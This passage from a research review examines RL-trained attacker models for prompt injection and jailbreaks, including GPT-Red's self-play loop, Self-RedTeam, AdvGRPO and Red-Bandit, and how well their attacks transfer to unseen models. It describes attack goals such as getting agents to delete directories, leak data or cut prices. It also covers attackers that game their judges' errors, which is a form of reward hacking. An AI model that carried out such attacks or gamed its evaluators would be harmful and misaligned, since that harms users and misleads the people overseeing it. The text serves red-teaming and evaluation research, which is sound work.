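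Shilov and colleagues ran the closest existing test comparing varied training targets with robust ones. They trained three RL-Hammer attackers for the same length of time, each against two models. One attacker trained against undefended models from different families, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3.1 8B. The other two trained against GPT-OSS-20B and a version of it hardened with SecAlign for one attacker and HoS for the other. Each attacker then wrote one set of 100 attacks for nine models that were not used in training. The table shows the four models on which the attackers had much success, with reasoning effort set to medium where available.

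| Unseen target | Two undefended families | GPT-OSS-20B with and without SecAlign | GPT-OSS-20B with and without HoS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% | 91% | 74% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69% | 90% | 54% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24% | 75% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 43% | 6% |

The attacker trained against the SecAlign pair did best on all four, beating the one trained against the HoS pair by 17 to 37 points and the one trained against two undefended families by 19 to 51 points. So training against a robust version of a familiar model can help more than adding a second family. But the HoS attacker did no better than the undefended-families attacker on two of the four, and at low reasoning effort the SecAlign attacker was the weakest of the three on both Gemini models. Robustness seems to help only if the defence forces the attacker to learn attacks that also work on other models. Each attacker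 was trained only once, and GPT-OSS-120B is related to both members of the hardened pairs.

The evidence that a variety of targets helps is weaker. The TRACE attacker's advantage of 8 to 11 points on Gemini is the clearest example, but its two targets may have been more useful to train against than Gemma. In RL-Hammer's results, the pool with three targets had the highest average on unseen models, but it was also the only pool that included GPT-5. Having a suitably robust target seems to explain more of the gain than the number of targets does.

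Separating the explanations would take four kinds of attacker: one trained on a single weak model, one on two weak models from different families, one on a single robust model, and one on two robust models from different families. All four would need the same number of updates and target replies. Comparing attackers trained on one family with those trained on two would measure the effect of variety, and comparing those trained on weak models with those trained on robust ones would measure the effect of robustness. A fifth attacker, trained twice as long on the single robust model, would measure the effect of more training. TRACE without its refusal penalty would suit this experiment because its untrained attacker already succeeds about a fifth of the time on GPT-OSS and Llama, so training can start on a robust model alone. The researchers would need to train each attacker with several random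 seeds and test it on models from families that none of the attackers had trained on.

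## Training against defenders that learn, and adapting during the attack

An attacker learns little more from a frozen target once it has found the target's weak points, and adding more frozen targets only delays this. In self-play, the target trains too. The attacker earns rewards for attacks that work and the target earns them for resisting, so an attack that earns a reward now may earn nothing a few updates later.

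In the three-attack example, training against a defender that learns could help transfer or fail to. An attacker trained on target 1 settles on type a. If the target learns to resist a, type b becomes the best choice, and if it learns to resist b as well, only c is left. An attacker that kept all three types would do well on both targets. But training rewards only what currently works, so the attacker may have forgotten a and b by the time it relies on c, which succeeds 10% of the time against the original target 1. Self-play should therefore produce a more general attacker only if the attacker keeps its old attacks, or if its new ones also work on defenders that never learned to resist the old ones.

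### The GPT-Red training loop

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red this way at OpenAI. They start the attacker and the defenders from models that already reason well, then repeat these steps:

1. The trainer picks a task for an AI agent and one defender from the group to carry it out.
2. The trainer chooses where the attack may go, usually in the output of one tool, and gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the agent to delete a directory.
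3. The attacker writes drafts, tries them on the defender and submits one final attack. The trainer discards the trial runs.
4. Programs and judge models check that the attack obeys the rules. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The trainer inserts the attack, and the defender continues the task from that point.
6. The attacker earns a reward for reaching its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task.
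7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The defender can't win by refusing everything, because it must also finish the task. The validity check matters for transfer because it limits GPT-Red to changing one tool response or a few ordinary files, roughly what an outsider could control. Without that limit, GPT-Red could earn rewards for attacks that alter parts of the task no real attacker can reach, and those attacks wouldn't work against a deployed agent.

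In a smaller run, the attacker's success rate rose and fell as the defender learned to resist each new kind of attack. The attacker began with simple attempts to override the defender's instructions and only later in training produced more complex attacks, including ones that imitate the defender's own reasoning.

### Later attackers against earlier defenders

To check for forgetting, the researchers saved copies of both models during a run and tested attackers from each stage against defenders from each stage. With few exceptions, each later attacker did better than the one before it against every defender. An attacker that had forgotten what worked against early defenders would have got worse against them, so this run shows little sign of forgetting. Tseng and colleagues saw something similar in Go, where attackers usually beat defenders from earlier rounds.

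The defenders in this test were all versions of one model. Each attacker had already trained against the earlier versions, so only those from later in the run were new to it, and the early attackers did poorly against those. The test therefore shows that the attacker kept improving, but it gives little evidence of how the attacker would do against an unrelated model.

Wallace and colleagues also trained attackers against a defender that didn't learn. These attackers did well mainly against that defender and worse against held-out ones, and they were more prone to mode collapse. This is the most direct evidence that self-play improves transfer, but the paper gives no figures for it, so the improvement could be small or large.

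A learning defender isn't enough by itself, because early self-play runs with a single defender also often ended in mode collapse. The researchers found that training against many defenders, especially ones robust to different kinds of attack, encouraged the attacker to probe each model for its own weakness. In the three-attack example, the best single attack type averages 55% across the two targets, while an attacker that first identifies its target averages 85%. Probing therefore adds 30 points, but it would add nothing if there were only one target.

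The evidence for this tailoring comes from the replay test described earlier. The nine defenders in that test were frozen, so it supports training against many models more than it supports self-play. GPT-Red combined defenders that learn, variety among those defenders, trial runs and an unusually large amount of computing. Nobody has measured how much each of these contributed to its success on new models.

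### One model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* tests self-play on a much smaller scale. Its method, Self-RedTeam, uses one model as both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and the defender answers without seeing the attacker's reasoning. The attacker earns a reward if the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request, and also for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless. A training run takes two to four hours on four graphics processors.

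The researchers compared this with training only the attacker against a fixed defender. They had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks from each attacker into 35 known tactics, then calculated an effective number of tactics:

N = 2^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of attacks that use tactic i. N is 1 if every attack uses the same tactic and 35 if the attacks are spread evenly over all 35 tactics. The attacker trained alone used one tactic, wrapping the request in a detailed story or setting, in 86.3% of its attacks, and its N was 1.9. The self-play attacker used its most common tactic in 29.8% of its attacks, and its N was 4.6.

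This agrees with OpenAI's observation about mode collapse and quantifies it. The cause is less clear, because self-play both let the defender learn and trained the attacker's weights on defending. With shared weights, Llama attackers sometimes began refusing to write attacks, apparently because safety training for the defender's role carried over.

The study tests the defenders on new opponents, but it doesn't run the self-play attacker and the attacker trained alone against models that neither had faced, so we don't know whether 4.6 tactics transfer better than 1.9. The researchers could test this by running the attacker from each of the five models they trained with Self-RedTeam against the other four, and comparing the results with those of attackers trained alone. Variety may matter less than whether one tactic works on many models, since the fictional framing that AdvGRPO's single-message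 attacker used almost every time transferred well.

### Two models trained in turn

AdvGRPO, the method from *Learning to Attack and Defend*, can also train both the attacker and the defender, as separate models. The Microsoft team paired a Qwen2.5-7B defender with a 7B or 14B attacker from the same family and switched between training the attacker and the defender every ten steps. Half of each defender batch was harmless requests, to discourage the defender from refusing everything.

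The attacker had to train alone first, because the defender improved faster when both models started from scratch. Rejecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones, so the attacker faced another version of the cold start. Skipping the attacker's early training raised the defender's average failure rate on a set of adversarial requests from 21.8% to 32.1%, though results without that training varied widely across the three runs.

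The AdvGRPO transfer results described earlier came from attackers trained alone against a fixed GPT-4.1. The team didn't test its co-trained attackers on unseen defenders, but the co-trained defenders provide indirect evidence of what those attackers learned. Training with the 14B attacker cut attack success against the defender from 18.8% to 4.7% on HarmBench, but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on a collection of jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt an unrestricted persona. The team suggests that its attacker used too narrow a range of attacks to prepare the defender for persona jailbreaks.

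If so, a learning defender did not keep this attacker varied, which seems to conflict with the Self-RedTeam result, possibly because the AdvGRPO attacker had already settled on a few approaches when it was trained alone. The two studies also used different training algorithms. Microsoft's detailed measurements of variety come from attackers facing a fixed GPT-4.1, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. The team proposes training against a more diverse group of defenders, as OpenAI did.

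### Trying drafts on the target

GPT-Red's query tool returns the defender's response to a draft attack, feedback from judge models, and often the probabilities that the defender assigned to its words. GPT-Red can also run programs, so it can test many drafts at once. In one published example, it wrote a script that sent five versions of an attack to the defender five times each. Four versions worked every time and the other worked once, and GPT-Red submitted one of the four. In another example, it found a secret number by repeatedly narrowing the range.

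The secret number is useless against any other defender, but the search procedure could work on many. To separate the two kinds of knowledge, write the attacker as

p ~ π(· | g, h)

where p is the submitted attack, g is the goal and h is the record of trial runs against the current target. In blind transfer h is empty, so the attack depends only on the goal and on what training put into the weights. With queries, the attack also depends on this target's replies. The ASR with trial runs minus the ASR without them measures adaptation, and the rest is what the attacker can do blind. A high ASR with queries is therefore compatible with poor blind transfer. For a developer testing its own model, this may not matter, since it can allow as many trial runs as it likes. It matters more for judging what an outsider could do without being noticed.

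Trial runs also make single-attempt success rates harder to compare. If each draft has a 5% chance of working reliably, an attacker that submits its first draft succeeds 5% of the time, while one that tests 20 independent drafts and submits the best succeeds 64% of the time. Both results would appear in a table as ASR@1, so a fair comparison has to count every query to the target, including trial runs.

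Wallace and colleagues tested adaptation during the attack using an attacker model that had no red-team training. Each task was to make a GPT-5-series model break a developer's instructions, and a task counted as a success if at least one attack worked. With the same number of queries, the attacker succeeded more often when it could read each reply and revise than when it made independent attempts, and this advantage grew with the number of queries. The paper plots the gain but doesn't state its size. The attacker's weights were the same in both conditions, so the gain came from using the replies, not from training.

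Training seems to improve how an attacker uses its queries. On scenarios from the 2025 prompt-injection contest, GPT-Red beat GPT-5.5 at the same number of queries and tended to make more queries. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, so this is close to a comparison of the same attacker before and after training. GPT-Red may have become better at learning from replies, or it may have written better first drafts. Comparing the two models' success before their first query would help distinguish these explanations.

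### GPT-Red outside its training tasks

OpenAI tested GPT-Red in several settings that differed from its training. The table also shows whether the target model was new to it.

| Test | Target | New to GPT-Red? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest scenarios | GPT-5.1 | Probably | Success in 84% of scenarios, 13% for people |
| Vending machine | Live agent, model not named | Unknown | All three goals achieved |
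| Ten data-theft tasks | Coding agent using GPT-5.4 mini | Unknown | More successes than GPT-5.5, shown only in a chart |
| Contest scenarios | GPT-5.6 | Yes, but it trained on GPT-Red's attacks | Under 4% of attempts |

Wallace and colleagues report that the 84% and 13% come from OpenAI's own copy of the contest, whose scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. Self-play accounts for only part of this 71-point gap. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human red teamers when it wrote one attack without any trial runs, and adding only the query tool made it much more successful. The transfer gain is GPT-Red's lead over GPT-5.5 with the same tool, which OpenAI plots but does not state as a number in the text. GPT-5.1 was also a fairly easy target by OpenAI's later standards, because it came out before the company began training its models on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors.

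The vending machine agent, built by Andon Labs, takes orders and sets prices in an OpenAI office. GPT-Red had to get the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. It first practised on a simulation that closely mirrored the real agent and let it see the agent's actions. It then replayed an attack from the simulation on the live agent and achieved all three goals. This shows that an attacker with a good simulation can practise away from the live system, but it is only one case, and someone without inside help might struggle to build so close a copy.

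In the third test, GPT-Red attacked OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, on ten tasks that involved leaking data. The attacker worked on all ten in a single session, choosing which to try next and using what it learned from one task on others. OpenAI ran GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 three times each. They progressed at a similar rate on the easier tasks, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. This is evidence that training helped on hard cases, but ten tasks are too few to measure reliably how much.

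### Which defenders were really new

These tests are better evidence about new tasks than about new models. The GPT-Red paper says the attacker trained against past OpenAI models up to and including GPT-5.5, but it doesn't list them all. It describes the GPT versions in its replay test, the latest of which was GPT-5.2, as held out, so GPT-5.1 would be an unseen target if the test included it. For GPT-5.4 mini, the paper says only that the ten tasks were held out.

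GPT-5.6 is the only named target that GPT-Red can't have trained against, because OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 after finishing GPT-Red. But OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The success rate below 4% therefore measures how well a defender learned to resist this attacker, and is little evidence of how the attacker would do against an unseen model that hadn't been trained on its attacks. The rate is also an average over attempts, so we can't compare it directly with the 84% figure, which is a share of scenarios. If attempts were independent, a 4% chance of success on each would give a 34% chance of at least one success in ten.

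Some of GPT-Red's attacks were harder for GPT-5.6 to resist. OpenAI ranked stored attacks by how often they had succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. OpenAI also tested the model on task types left out of training. Across these tests, GPT-5.6's success rate as a defender ranged from just over 50% to 89%, though grading errors keep any model from reaching 100%. GPT-5.6 resisted essentially all the attacks that human red teamers had written for the contest.

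Resistance to GPT-Red did not make the whole model family resistant to other attackers. Yin and colleagues' small attacker still reached an ASR@10 of 45.0% against GPT-5.6-Terra, though on different tasks. New attackers similarly beat the retrained Go programs. GPT-Red's low success rate on GPT-5.6 is therefore not a reliable estimate of the model's general robustness.

OpenAI names only its own language models as targets. GPT-Red also started as an OpenAI model, and it may share training data and methods with the targets. Its ability to search for weaknesses might carry over to Claude, Gemini or an open model, but the paper doesn't test this. An independent test could use contest scenarios on several companies' models, with the same number of queries for GPT-Red and GPT-5.5. It would also need to withhold word probabilities, since other companies may not provide them.

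### Choosing among trained styles

Red-Bandit, the method of Ziakas and colleagues whose ten attackers trained without any target model, leaves the adapting to the test. Its bandit chooses among the attackers' styles, such as role play, slang or historical scenarios, according to which have worked on the current target. One version gives each style i a score after t trials,

scoreᵢ = x̄ᵢ + √2 · √(ln t / nᵢ)

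where x̄ᵢ is the style's success rate so far and nᵢ is the number of times the bandit has tried it. The second term is larger for styles with few trials, so the bandit keeps returning to them. The other version uses the most successful style 90% of the time and a random one otherwise.

A test against Llama 3.1 8B separates the effect of training from the effect of adapting during the attack. The table shows ASR@1, where any answer without a stock refusal phrase counts as a success.

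| Attackers | Random style | Style chosen by the bandit |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 38.5% | 50.9% |
| Trained | 55.8% | 58.7% |

The attackers with random styles ignored the target's replies, so the 17-point difference between the trained and untrained versions is a transfer gain from training alone. It is also an unusually clean measure of transfer, because there was no source model to overfit to. The bandit added 12 points for the untrained attackers, which implies that it carried what it learned from one request to the next. For the trained attackers it added only 3 points, or about three of the 104 test requests, which could easily be due to chance.

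The bandit looks stronger with more attempts, but much of the improvement comes from the extra attempts themselves. In the first version, Red-Bandit had an ASR@1 of 30.8% on GPT-3.5, 24.0% on GPT-4o-mini and 29.8% on GPT-4o. Ten independent attempts at those rates would succeed about 97%, 94% and 97% of the time. The reported ASR@10 was 98.1%, 92.2% and 93.3%. In practice, independent attempts would succeed somewhat less often than calculated because some requests are harder than others, so the bandit may have helped a little. A fair test would compare it with ten attempts in random styles.

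Ziakas and colleagues also suggest using the bandit's choices to diagnose each model's weaknesses. Both versions chose hypothetical questions most often on Llama 3.1 8B. But on each of the three closed models, one version chose historical scenarios most often, while the other most often chose uncommon dialects on GPT-3.5 (71.3% of the time) and GPT-4o-mini (45.6%), and slang on GPT-4o (45.8%). If several styles work about equally well, a bandit that mostly repeats its best style so far can keep choosing whichever succeeds first. Testers would need to repeat the run several times before concluding that a model is especially vulnerable to slang.

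## How far the success rates can be trusted

Two studies have tested GLM-5.3-Flash with attackers that trained only on other models. Limbach and colleagues, who developed IHO, report a success rate of 92.5%, and Yin and colleagues report 22.3%. The first attacker sought harmful answers, had 128 attempts per request and was scored by a judge model. The second tried to divert an agent from its user's task and had ten attempts. The tests differ too much for these rates to show which attacker transfers better. Comparisons within one study are more reliable, but judging errors, the number of attempts allowed and the choice of tasks and targets can still make transfer look better or worse than it is.

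### How judge errors distort a comparison

Suppose an attacker really succeeds in a share a of its attempts. If the judge recognises a share t of the successes and wrongly counts a share f of the failures, the expected ASR is

ta + f(1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally vulnerable models, each with a true attack success rate (ASR) of 50%. The judge is right about 80% of the answers from each, but it gives the first an ASR of 46% and the second 60%. This happens if, on the first model, it marks 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed ones as successful, and on the second, 90% and 30%. If the second were the source model and the first an unseen target, the 14-point gap would look like a loss in transfer.

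Judge errors can also make transfer look smaller than it is. If t and f are the same for the trained and untrained attackers, the measured transfer gain is the true gain multiplied by t − f. In the example, t − f is 0.6 for both models, so a true gain of 50 points would be measured as 30. The gain can look too large if the judge records more false successes for the trained attacker than for the untrained one.

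The choice of judge can reverse which model appears more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak with a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when scored by a rule-based judge, but 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet when scored by a ChatGPT judge.

### What people find when they check

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, ran five attacks on four open models. They collected human ratings of 6,642 answers that StrongREJECT, the judge that also supplies IHO's reward, had scored as harmful. By the paper's counts, the raters judged only 1,437 of them harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints 78% beside that number, apparently by mistake.) On a sample that was half harmful and half harmless, four other judges were right only slightly more than half the time.

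The sample left out everything that StrongREJECT had scored as harmless, including the plain refusals that most judges recognise, so judges don't necessarily misread half of all answers. But a single flagged answer is still weak evidence that an attack worked. Adding more judges may not help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes. When three of the judges were wrong about an answer, the fourth usually was too.

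Limbach and colleagues checked their own results in a similar way. One researcher, who didn't know which attack or model had produced each answer, labelled about 100 flagged answers for each combination of attack and target. The judge had flagged only 65 answers for the untrained attacker against Circuit Breakers, so the researcher labelled them all. With the human labels, the ASR fell from 36.7% to 11.7%, which would fit 22 and 7 successes on 60 behaviours. The judge's figure was more than three times the human one. Overstating the untrained attacker's success like this can make training look less useful than it is.

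For the other combinations, the researchers estimated a corrected ASR from the labelled sample:

(1/B) Σ [1 − (1 − p)^K]

B is the number of behaviours, K the number of flagged answers for each behaviour, and p the share of flagged answers that are really harmful. If p is 0.5, a behaviour with one flagged answer counts as half a success, and one with five counts as 97% of a success. The paper shows the corrected rates only in a chart. The correction lowers rates most on Circuit Breakers, but the trained attackers still succeed far more often than the untrained one, and they still succeed often against GLM.

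The formula works only if false successes are spread evenly across behaviours. Suppose ten behaviours have ten flagged answers each, all genuine for three behaviours and all false for the other seven. The formula gives 97%, but the true rate is 30%. The formula also ignores harmful answers that the judge missed, which lowers its estimate. The researcher labelled IHO's attacks only when they targeted the model the attacker had trained on, so the transferred attacker's 92.5% on GLM has not been corrected using human labels.

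### Mistakes that travel with the attacker

An attacker that exploits its judge's mistakes can appear to transfer very well even when no model has given any harmful help. Suppose the attacker learns to request grim fiction that contains no usable instructions, and the judge wrongly counts 40% of these stories as harmful. Most models will write such a story, so the attacker scores about 40% on its source and on every unseen target scored by the same judge. Retention is then close to 100% and the home advantage is close to zero. If the untrained attacker scores 5%, the transfer gain is 35 points.

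One check is to score the attacks with a judge that was not used in training. Limbach and colleagues used the HarmBench classifier. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on held-out behaviours after 512 attempts, for attackers tested on the model they trained against. An answer counted as a success only if it scored above 0.8.

| Target | StrongREJECT, untrained | StrongREJECT, trained | HarmBench, untrained | HarmBench, trained |
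|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 53% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 97% | 95% | 97% |
| Llama 3 8B | 50% | 80% | 88% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with detector | 30% | 65% | 65% | 70% |
| Circuit Breakers | 25% | 72% | 50% | 60% |
| Circuit Breakers with detector | 20% | 57% | 30% | 35% |
| Latent adversarial training | 23% | 45% | 33% | 53% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 23% | 53% | 28% | 53% |

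Training added 33 points on average according to the judge that supplied the reward, but only 10 according to the HarmBench judge. On the three undefended models, the HarmBench rates were already too high to rise much. The rate on Circuit Breakers had room to rise, but the gain there was still only 10 points by HarmBench, compared with 47 by the reward judge. The researchers conclude that the improvements mostly persist, which is true of their direction but not of their size. HarmBench also makes mistakes, though, and some of the difference between the judges may come from failed attacks by the untrained attacker that HarmBench counted as successes.

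*RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests transfer with a judge that had no role in training, OpenAI's Moderation API. The attacker is a small language model that replaces a few words in a harmful request. It trained without a target chatbot, earning rewards for misleading Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier. The researchers then attacked three chatbots and scored the answers with either Llama Guard 4 or the Moderation API. They report the share of answers judged safe, which the next table converts to ASR.

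| Target | Llama Guard 4, untrained | Llama Guard 4, trained | Moderation API, untrained | Moderation API, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 13.0% | 18.0% | 14.7% | 19.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 84.5% | 88.5% | 38.5% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.3% | 7.4% | 15.6% | 16.0% |

On GPT-5.4-mini, the transfer gain was 5.1 points when scored by the judge used in training, but only 0.4 when scored by the held-out judge. On GPT-3.5-Turbo, the held-out judge gave the larger gain, so the training judge doesn't always favour the attacker. The trained attacker's success rates have standard errors of 2.6 to 4.9 points, and only the 19.5-point gain on GPT-3.5-Turbo is clearly too large to be chance.

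The Moderation API was also not a fully independent check, because it helped select the attacks it scored. During an attack, the attacker keeps changing words until the judge in use flags an answer or the queries run out. Scoring the same saved set of answers with both judges would be a cleaner test.

### Checking actions instead of answers

When the target is an agent, a program can check what the agent did, as in Nellessen and Kachman's tests of Slingshot. A language model helped set Slingshot's training reward but did not score those tests, so an attacker that learned to fool that model would have earned more reward without raising its attack success rate. Slingshot's 57.8% on DeepSeek is therefore stronger evidence than a similar figure from a jailbreak study that scores its results with the judge used in training.

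A program can still miss an agent that does the same harm in a way the program doesn't check for. No simple program can determine whether an essay contains dangerous help, so jailbreak studies can't avoid judges altogether.

### One attempt or 512

The transfer studies report success after 1, 10, 128 or 512 attempts, and these rates cannot be reliably converted into one another. For example, the attacker that Yin and colleagues trained against models up to GPT-5.6-Terra succeeded against Muse-Spark-1.3 in 6.7% of single attempts and 22.0% of the time when given ten attempts. The ten-attempt rate would have been 50% (1 − 0.933^10) if attempts were independent and all test cases equally hard.

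The rate is lower because successes cluster on some cases. Both figures would be consistent with each attempt having a 30% chance of success in about 23% of cases and no chance in the rest. Ten attempts would then find nearly all the vulnerable cases, and further attempts would add almost nothing. The type of task explains little of this clustering, since applying the formula separately to the GitHub, shopping and daily-life cases still predicts a rate above 45%.

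When an attacker's successes are clustered in a few cases, its ranking against another attacker can change with the number of attempts allowed. Suppose a narrow attacker succeeds 30% of the time on a quarter of the cases and never on the others, while a more varied one succeeds 5% of the time on every case. With one attempt per case, the narrow attacker is ahead, succeeding on an average of 7.5% of cases to the varied one's 5%. With ten attempts per case, the varied attacker is ahead, succeeding at least once on 40% of cases to the narrow one's 24%.

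For a fair comparison, the untrained attacker must get as many attempts as the trained one, because repetition alone can produce a high success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B 160 supposedly harmful requests 50 times each, with no jailbreak and with the model set to answer very randomly. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one answer as a success.

More attempts also give the judge more chances to be wrong, as Limbach and colleagues point out. If a judge independently mistakes 1% of harmless answers for harmful ones, an attack that never works will score about 10% after ten attempts, 72% after 128 and 99% after 512. Judge errors probably cluster too, which would reduce this effect. But Schwinn and colleagues found a clear effect in Best-of-N, an attack that sends up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest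 success rate of any attack before correction for false successes and the lowest afterwards.

A stricter threshold partly solves the problem. At the lower threshold of 0.5, every trained IHO attacker scored close to 100%, but the untrained attacker also reached 85% on Circuit Breakers. Training therefore appears to add only 15 points there, compared with 47 at the stricter threshold.

### Which tasks and which models

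Nellessen and Kachman chose tasks that kept the untrained attacker's success rate on the source model close to zero. Another problem is that they built their pool of 575 tasks from a smaller set of scenarios by changing names, files and wording. Several of the 41 test tasks may therefore be variants of one scenario, or of a training task, in which case the results rest on fewer than 41 independent cases.

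Some collections of test requests include harmless ones. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests about politics that a published comparison had treated as violations of OpenAI's policy and found only one clear violation. An untrained attacker will succeed easily on such requests, which leaves less room for training to raise the success rate on new models.

Cost and access also limit the choice of targets. OpenAI suspended Limbach and colleagues' account during early experiments, even though they had a research grant for red teaming, and they then decided not to attack Anthropic's models. *RL-ATTACK* left out GPT-5, Claude and Gemini Pro because of the risk of bans. Yin and colleagues couldn't afford to train against GPT-5.6-Sol. Studies therefore tend to test models that are open, cheap or less strictly policed. If the companies that police their services most strictly also defend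 their models best, published averages overstate how well attackers transfer to those models. Bans are also a defence, since they may stop an attacker long before its 512th attempt.

The same model may be harder to attack in one study than in another because the studies use different settings. Limbach and colleagues set GLM's reasoning to low, while Yin and colleagues mainly tested GPT-5.6 at medium, and Nellessen and Kachman told their agents to be vigilant about security. Such settings can have irregular effects. On the GitHub tasks, GPT-5.6-Terra was slightly harder to attack at medium reasoning effort than at low or high.

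Many of the transfer results come from a single training run, and another run might have given a different success rate. In *RL-ATTACK*, four versions of the attacker, trained with different settings, did equally well on the requests used to choose between them, but their success rates on other requests ranged from 78% to 98%.

Yin and colleagues give no error bars for their transfer results. With 560 test cases, the 22.0% success rate on Muse-Spark-1.3 has a margin of error of about 3.4 points either way. The true margin must be wider, because those cases reuse only 60 user tasks and the calculation doesn't include differences between training runs.

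### A reporting standard

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers define exactly what an ASR measures, check that the requests are really harmful, and report the judge's accuracy separately for each target and attack. A transfer study that avoided the faults above would also do the following:

1. Run the transferred and untrained attackers on the same cases with the same number of queries, including trial runs. Add an attacker trained on the target where the budget allows.
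2. Publish the number of attempts and successes for every case. From c successes in m attempts, anyone can estimate the chance of at least one success in k attempts as 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.
3. Check actions with a program where possible. Otherwise, use a judge that had no part in training or in selecting attacks, and have people label about 100 answers for each attacker and target, including some that the judge scored as harmless.
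4. Explain how the tasks were chosen and give results for the unfiltered pool as well.
5. List every target considered, with the reason for leaving any out, and give each one's version, system prompt, filters and reasoning effort.
6. Train at least three attackers on each source with different random seeds, and report the results of each.

Human labelling and repeated training are expensive, but the counts for each case are easy to publish. They would let readers compare a study that used ten attempts with one that used 512.
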